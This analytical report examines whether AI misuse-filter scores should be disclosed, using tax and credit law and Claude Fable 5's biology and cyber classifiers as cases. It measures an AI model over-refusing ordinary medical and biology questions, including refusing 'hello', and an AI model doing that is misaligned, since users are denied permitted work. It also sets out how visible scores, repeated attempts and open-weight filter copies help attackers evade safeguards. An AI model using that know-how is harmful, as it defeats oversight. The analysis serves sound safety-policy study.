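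Partial disclosure can be better than full disclosure or none. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people above 1.9 deserve acceptance, and the real cut-off is 2. If everyone knows the cut-off, everyone above 1 finds it worthwhile to raise their score to 2, and the rule classifies only 55% of people correctly. If people instead believe there is a 90% chance that the cut-off is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, those below 1.8 raise their scores no further than 1.8 and fail. Those already above 1.8 raise their scores to 2 only if they are within 0.1 of it, so the people accepted are exactly those who deserve it.

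Uncertainty works here because each person gets one attempt. With a misuse filter, a requester who failed at 1.8 would try 2 next, so uncertainty gives much less protection unless the provider limits the number of tries. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows another reason secrecy can fail when people face a classifier repeatedly. If they can't see the current rule, they respond to a weighted average of past rules, and the decision-maker can make more mistakes than if it had published the current rule.

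A provider could also add random noise to the scores it releases. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) cites a proof that random decisions or noisy measurements can improve accuracy when people adapt to the classifier. However, someone who can submit the same request many times could average the noise away.

### Tax audits and credit refusals

American law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keep one score secret and requires lenders to disclose another. The IRS gives individual tax returns a score, known as DIF, for how likely an audit is to change the tax owed. Staff review the highest-scoring returns and choose some to audit. Section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code lets the agency withhold its selection standards, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

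Lenders have to disclose far more. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific main reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the applicant's score, usually up to four. The lender doesn't have to publish the scoring formula.

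| | Tax audit score | Credit score | Misuse score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who loses from a miss | Other taxpayers | Mainly the lender | People outside the conversation |
| What a flag leads to | Human review, perhaps an audit | Refusal or a worse rate | Refusal, delay or a weaker model |
| Time between attempts | A year | Days to months | Seconds |

When a misuse filter misses a harmful request, the public can be harmed, as it is when the tax score misses an underpaid return. This supports keeping the scores secret. But an audited taxpayer can show receipts to an examiner and appeal the result, while a blocked requester may get no human review. In that respect the requester is more like a refused borrower and has a stronger claim than the taxpayer to be given a reason.

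Copying the credit rules in full is risky because people can reword a request much faster than they can improve a credit score. A borrower who learns that her card balances are too high needs weeks or months to pay them down, and each formal application for credit can lower her score slightly. Paying off debt also makes her a better risk, whereas an attacker who rewords a question still wants to hurt people. Some changes make a request safer, as when a student removes a laboratory detail she doesn't need, but a score can't show whether the requester has removed the danger or only disguised it.

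People study credit formulas even when the formulas are secret. Ghalme and colleagues mention the many websites that offer advice on raising a score, and a German campaign that collected people's credit records to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit bureau.

### What Anthropic reveals and what it charges

Anthropic has gradually told deployers more about refusals while making repeated attempts more expensive. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* warned deployers that a refusal came without any message. When Fable 5 launched in June, refusals included a category. At that point, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before the model had written anything, or count them towards the customer's rate limit, which caps how much they can send in a given time.

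Both rules have changed. According to the current documentation from Anthropic, every refused request counts towards the rate limit, and some categories also incur a charge:

| Category of refusal | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|
| Biology | Yes |
| Development of competing AI models | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Other harms | No |

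Anthropic tells users that the charge is meant "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". As of September 2026, it charges only in the categories where it measured the lowest false positive rates. Cyber is not one of them, which spares many honest security professionals, but the charge therefore deters nobody from testing the cyber filter.

Some legitimate users still pay the charge. Anthropic says beneficial life sciences work can trigger the biology classifier, and it advises professional biologists not to use Fable 5 for their research. If Anthropic counts false positives for billing the same way it does elsewhere, a flag on restricted drug research isn't one. A scientist who uses Fable 5 anyway may pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

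The cost of blocked attempts would be small for a determined attacker. If a provider charges $10 per million tokens and each attempt uses 1,000 tokens, 10,000 blocked attempts would cost $100. The cost matters more for very long prompts or automated attacks with millions of attempts.

Limiting the number of attempts is more effective. Suppose a provider bans an account after 20 blocked requests. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, an attacker has about a 0.2% chance of succeeding before the ban. If visible scores raised the chance per attempt to 1 in 40, the attacker would succeed about 40% of the time. A ban therefore works much better if the scores are hidden, although an attacker with many accounts gets 20 attempts from each.

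Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that was completely hidden from users. It made the model less effective on requests about developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and quicker to release. This is the same trade-off as in strategic classification, where a rule that people can't test doesn't have to be as strict. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong choice and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

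### The case against secrecy

Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information can leak and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. A provider that relies on secrecy may also put off fixing a weak classifier. Hiding scores is useless if the filter is an open-weight model such as Llama Guard, because anyone can run a copy, read every score and try as many wordings as they like, with no charge and no risk of a ban. Wordings that get past the copy may also get past a private filter that makes similar mistakes.

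Secrecy also leaves honest users guessing why they were blocked. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic says that editing the previous message before retrying often helps. But a user who doesn't know which passage caused the block may delete the wrong one, much as the woman in the loan simulation changed figures that were already good enough.

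A score wouldn't help that user much, because a number like 0.82 doesn't identify the passage that raised it. Someone willing to test many versions could find the passage, but an explanation is more useful to a person who wants to fix an honest mistake once. Anthropic gives such explanations for refusals about the model's internal reasoning. Its documentation lists common causes, such as a form with a field labelled "reasoning", and suggests safer ways to get an explanation. For biology and cybersecurity refusals, it gives only the category and a short description. A lender that explained its refusals this vaguely would probably break the credit rules.

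More specific reasons for biology refusals would also help attackers. A provider could reduce this risk by having a person review each complaint before explaining the block. The delay would matter little to a researcher with one blocked question, but it would make thousands of attempts impractical for an attacker.

### Requesters, deployers and auditors

Scores help people evade a classifier when they can change a request and quickly see exactly how its score changes. This is a strong reason not to show live scores to anonymous requesters for the most dangerous categories of misuse. It is a weaker reason to withhold them from a hospital that has passed a provider's checks, as long as the hospital doesn't share them with its users. Showing scores to an unvetted deployer is no safer than showing them to an unvetted requester, because an attacker can open a developer account.

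The provider can also delay the scores. A hospital that wants to tune its threshold can use last month's scores, which are far less useful to someone rewording a request today. But the hospital couldn't use delayed scores to send a doubtful question to a senior pharmacist before the model answers it. For that, the provider could send the hospital's system a live signal that a request needs approval, without showing the score to the person who asked.

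An auditor can study stored requests after the event, without seeing live scores, and publish only error rates, including separate rates for different groups of users. American tax audits show why this matters. In 2023, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used confidential tax records to estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although its selection methods did not use race. Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers found this without the IRS telling any taxpayer how to avoid an audit.

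## What a strict threshold cost legitimate users of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a provider deliberately setting a strict threshold. Anthropic warned at launch that its filters would flag harmless questions, and outside testers measured how often they did. Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to flag far fewer of these questions. There is plenty of evidence about who was harmed by the wrong flags, but very little about how many dangerous biology requests got through before or after the change.

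### The launch filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because well-funded attackers might want help with risky research and its models had become much better at scientific work. As an example, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although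 Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a filter limited to known weapons could easily miss a question about virus shells.

Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In its August post on the biology filter, Anthropic wrote that it had expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. This fits the expected-cost rule, under which a provider blocks almost everything on a subject if the cost ratio is high enough.

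Anthropic also argued that waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier would have kept Fable 5 from everyone. Biologists would have had to use an older model for biology either way, so the broad filter let programmers and lawyers use Fable 5 sooner without leaving biologists worse off than a delay would have.

That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic had another option besides delay, which was to open vetted access for biologists on launch day. It promised such access within weeks, and by 1 September it had enrolled only the first participants.

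### Why the measured rates differ so much

Several organisations measured how often the filters were triggered. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI and from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks that AI models do on their own.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Share flagged |
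|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Office-work tasks | 2% |
| Anthropic | User sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks in many fields | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

The figures can all be right because they come from different kinds of requests. Artificial Analysis found few fallbacks in office work, where science rarely comes up. Most of the fallbacks in its general index came from graduate-level science exams. Vals AI's figure covers only the two subjects the filters were meant to catch.

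Anthropic counts a flagged session once, however many times a filter fires in it. The share of sessions flagged can be much higher than the share of requests flagged. If each request has a 0.1% chance of a flag, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one. But the share of sessions can also understate the burden on users, because those who learn that biology questions don't work may stop asking them.

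A classifier with an average block rate below 5% could still block every session from a profession that accounts for less than 5% of sessions. In Vals AI's scores, for example, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but moved the model from second place to 94th on graduate-level science questions.

### Medical questions

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed independent measurements in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They gave Fable 5 and three other models 6,845 questions from eight medical and biological tests, marked the answers against fixed keys and counted refusals separately. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28%. The table shows results for the four text-only tests.

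| Test | Questions | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, of those answered | Opus 4.8 correct, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these tests. Judging roughly from the last two columns, a user seems to lose little on the licensing exam and more on specialist questions when Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. However, Fable 5's scores leave out the questions it refused, which may have been easier or harder than the rest.

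Refusal rates varied widely even within a single exam. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the licensing exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. These shares imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic science questions and 3% of the clinical ones. A medical student revising biochemistry would therefore have been refused about ten times as often as one revising for a clinical exam. Among questions with images, Fable 5 refused 41.5% of those about tissue samples and none in the two radiology sets.

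The most extreme result came from a test on rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests. When they removed the description of the model as a clinical support system from those 1,115 requests, Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

Refusal rates varied widely by type of disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases in a group made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria, and 48.8% in another group, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these rates to the original wording, but the counts add up to 1,011 refusals in 1,115 cases, so the rates appear to come from the second test. Either way, the pattern has no obvious connection with biological weapons. The filter was also inconsistent within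 a single disease. Of three patients with Marfan syndrome, Fable 5 answered for two and refused for one.

Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback to Opus 4.8 in any of the 1,945 refusals and thought this contradicted Anthropic's description. The likelier explanation is that they used the API, where customers have to turn fallback on. Fallback would have made a large difference to their results. On MedQA, all three of the other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. A hospital that built a tool on the API and overlooked the setting would have had no answers to those questions, while someone using Anthropic's app would have had answers from Opus 4.8.

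Exam questions are not a sample of what doctors and students ask in practice, so these percentages are not false positive rates for real traffic. They are still good evidence that the filter flagged questions far outside dangerous research.

### Complaints from researchers

Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, a US research non-profit, tried Fable 5 soon after launch and found that it wouldn't answer anything, even "hello", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint as *Anthropic's new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. He objected to the idea "that one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask".

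Unutmaz suspected that the filter was reacting to biology in his chat history, which is plausible because Anthropic's filters check saved memories and files as well as the latest message. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports a similar complaint from a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. The filter fired at the start of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including some where the only input was "Hello". If earlier biology work caused these flags, some biologists lost access to Fable 5 for everything they did, including writing emails and code.

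Journalists testing Fable 5 also triggered the filter. Silicon Canals lists questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms that the model passed to Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, "What is protein?" triggered the filter the day after launch but got a normal answer within days. Anthropic may have adjusted the filter in between, or the filter may have been inconsistent. Either way, a measurement taken on one day may not hold on another.

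Anthropic told the Journal that it had been "necessary to be overly conservative" at first and said it was working to reduce unnecessary blocks. But the complaints resumed when Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after the government-ordered suspension. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reproduces a post in which Unutmaz called the model "as useless as before". His screenshot showed the model declining to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The notice users saw described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and acknowledged that they might flag safe, routine work.

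People post screenshots of absurd refusals and rarely of ordinary answers, so these examples don't show how often the filter fired. Some of the anger was also about a different guardrail. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton University, spoke of "uniform disdain" for a hidden one that made Fable 5 worse at AI development. Anthropic soon made that guardrail visible. The biology complaints are convincing mainly because they match the independent test results.

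### The August revision

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The company expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology, and said doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical work.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Requests in those areas now went to Opus 5, a newer and better fallback than Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

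The revision therefore helped the public much more than it helped researchers. Suppose 1,000 biology requests fell back before the change, 100 of them from researchers in restricted fields. If fallbacks drop to 150 but still include all 100 of the researchers' requests, the researchers' share rises from 10% to two-thirds. Fewer wrong flags also mean fewer complaints, so a provider that judged its filter by the number of complaints could easily conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

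Anthropic has described the 85% drop in two ways. In the August post, it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In the launch post for Fable 5.1, *Made with Fable 5.1*, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic may have meant the same result both times, but the two descriptions aren't equivalent. If elementary questions made up 80% of the fallbacks and only those fell, by 85%, the total would have fallen by 68%.

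If the first description is right and Anthropic tested both classifiers on the same requests, it now allows at least 85% of the biology requests that fell back under the launch classifier. At most 15% of the launch classifier's biology flags were therefore on content that Anthropic still wants to restrict, unless the new classifier misses some of what the old one caught.

### A looser threshold or a better classifier?

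Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the update as a loosening, while Anthropic mostly describes an improved classifier. Anthropic says it rewrote the rules that define restricted content, consulted experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier on new data made from the revised rules. It says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones (those that could serve good or bad ends).

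A diagram in the August post shows both changes. It arranges requests from clearly harmless on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use requests between them. Next to the dual-use requests is what Anthropic calls a safety margin, made up of requests that are very likely harmless but that the filter blocks anyway. At launch, the line between allowed and blocked requests was far to the left, so the margin was wide. In August, the line moved to the right and the margin shrank.

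Real classifiers give some dangerous requests low scores, and a strict threshold leaves a margin to catch them. If every dangerous request scored higher than every harmless one, Anthropic could have relaxed the threshold on the first day without letting anything dangerous through. Narrowing the margin without missing more dangerous requests requires a classifier that gives fewer of them low scores.

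Either explanation could account for an 85% fall in fallbacks. The figures below are invented. They cover a million biology requests, 100 of which are harmful.

| Filter | Legitimate requests flagged | Harmful requests caught, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 900,000 | 99 |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 135,000 | 90 |
| Better classifier | 135,000 | 99 |

Both revised filters flag 85% fewer legitimate requests. The better classifier does this without letting more harmful requests through. The looser threshold lets nine more through and makes 765,000 fewer wrong flags, or 85,000 fewer for each extra miss. It could be the right choice only if stopping one harmful request matters less than avoiding 85,000 unnecessary fallbacks. An outsider who knows only the 85% figure can't tell which row describes the real update.

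Anthropic's account is at least plausible. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 leading models on dangerous and harmless biology questions and found that a model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more harmless ones. Most models still gave substantial answers to some of the dangerous questions, so there was room to reduce both dangerous answers and unnecessary refusals.

A strict filter can also miss many threats. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it on routine research tasks and on tasks that hid a threat. The models refused routine work at significant rates and still failed to recognise many hidden threats. If the June filter had the same weakness, some of its wrong flags protected nobody, because an attacker who disguised a request well enough could have got past it anyway.

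### What Anthropic published about misses

At launch, Anthropic reported several attempts to break the cyber filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a programme that pays for successful attacks and found no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Another outside partner sent harmful requests about planning cyberattacks and developing attack code, some disguised with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

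The launch post has no comparable figures for the biology filter. The August post says only that Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. If ten requests in a million were harmful, "generally" could mean 80% of the time, which would let two of the ten through, or 99.9%, which would let through almost none.

Three questions therefore have no public answer. The first is whether the August update made Fable 5 more dangerous, and if so by how much. The second is how heavily Anthropic weighs missed misuse against wrong flags, which can't be calculated without the change in the detection rate as well as the change in wrong flags. The third is whether the strict June filter prevented any misuse that the August filter would have let through. If both filters catch the same harmful requests, the extra blocks over those two months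 prevented no misuse. That alone wouldn't make the June decision wrong, because Anthropic didn't yet have the better classifier and had to choose between a crude filter, a delay and a greater risk.

Anthropic could answer all three by running the June and August classifiers on the same set of attacks, ideally one it had not used to train either classifier, and publishing both detection rates. The biology projects described in its September threat report show that its classifiers block some worrying requests and don't block others, but a handful of cases isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

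### The safety margin in Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic expects this margin to block some harmless and borderline work while it works to make the classifiers more accurate and harder to evade. The new classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

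For the cyber classifiers, Anthropic measured both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked legitimate ones. The Fable 5.1 classifiers got the maximum score on a test set of harmful cyber requests. To measure wrong blocks, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as writing secure code or repairing known flaws. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. These results are better evidence of an improved classifier than anything Anthropic has published about the biology update.

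A test on which the classifier already scores perfectly can't show whether it became worse at catching harder attacks. Part of the fall in blocks also came from the decision to allow searches for software flaws in source code, though not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to search. The launch post describes the 60% improvement both as fewer false positives and as fewer interventions, but these are different because an intervention can be a correct flag under the old policy.

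Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, according to the system card. The launch post says that these include the August improvements and that life sciences research still goes to an Opus model. A virologist who moved to Fable 5.1 in September would therefore have found the same restrictions, unless Anthropic had admitted her to its programme for Mythos.

Outside measurements don't show how much the overall burden fell. Artificial Analysis reports that fallback models produced about 4% of the output on its index when it tested Fable 5.1, but the earlier figure of 8% was a share of tasks. If fallbacks tend to happen on questions with short answers, the share of output could be half the share of tasks even if the filter had not changed.

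### Comparable figures for OpenAI

Okonkwo and colleagues also gave their questions to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a refusal rate of 0.0% on all four text tests. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is much less capable than Fable 5, so an attacker would gain less from it. Anthropic's older models also refused almost nothing in the same tests. The GPT-5 result therefore doesn't show that OpenAI has found a better balance. A fair comparison would use an OpenAI model similar in ability to Fable 5, with its current biology filters switched on.

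OpenAI published a detection rate for the second monitor in ChatGPT agent's biology filters, which was 84% on deliberately difficult examples. Anthropic didn't publish a detection rate for Fable 5. OpenAI's figure doesn't show how often an ordinary biologist would encounter the filter. For Fable 5, outsiders know roughly how often users encountered the filter but not how much it missed. The two sets of figures can't be used to rank the companies, because they describe different products a year apart and measure different things.

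Axios reports in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that both companies reserve unrestricted access in cybersecurity for vetted users. But similar policies can produce very different numbers of wrong blocks, depending on the classifier and its threshold.

*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models on biology prompts built from public databases of drug targets and pathogen proteins. It notes that companies now compete on claims of fewer unnecessary refusals, and finds that no shared evidence supports those claims for scientific work. Anthropic's 85% figure is one such claim, since the company chose the requests, ran the test and compared the new filter only with its own earlier one.
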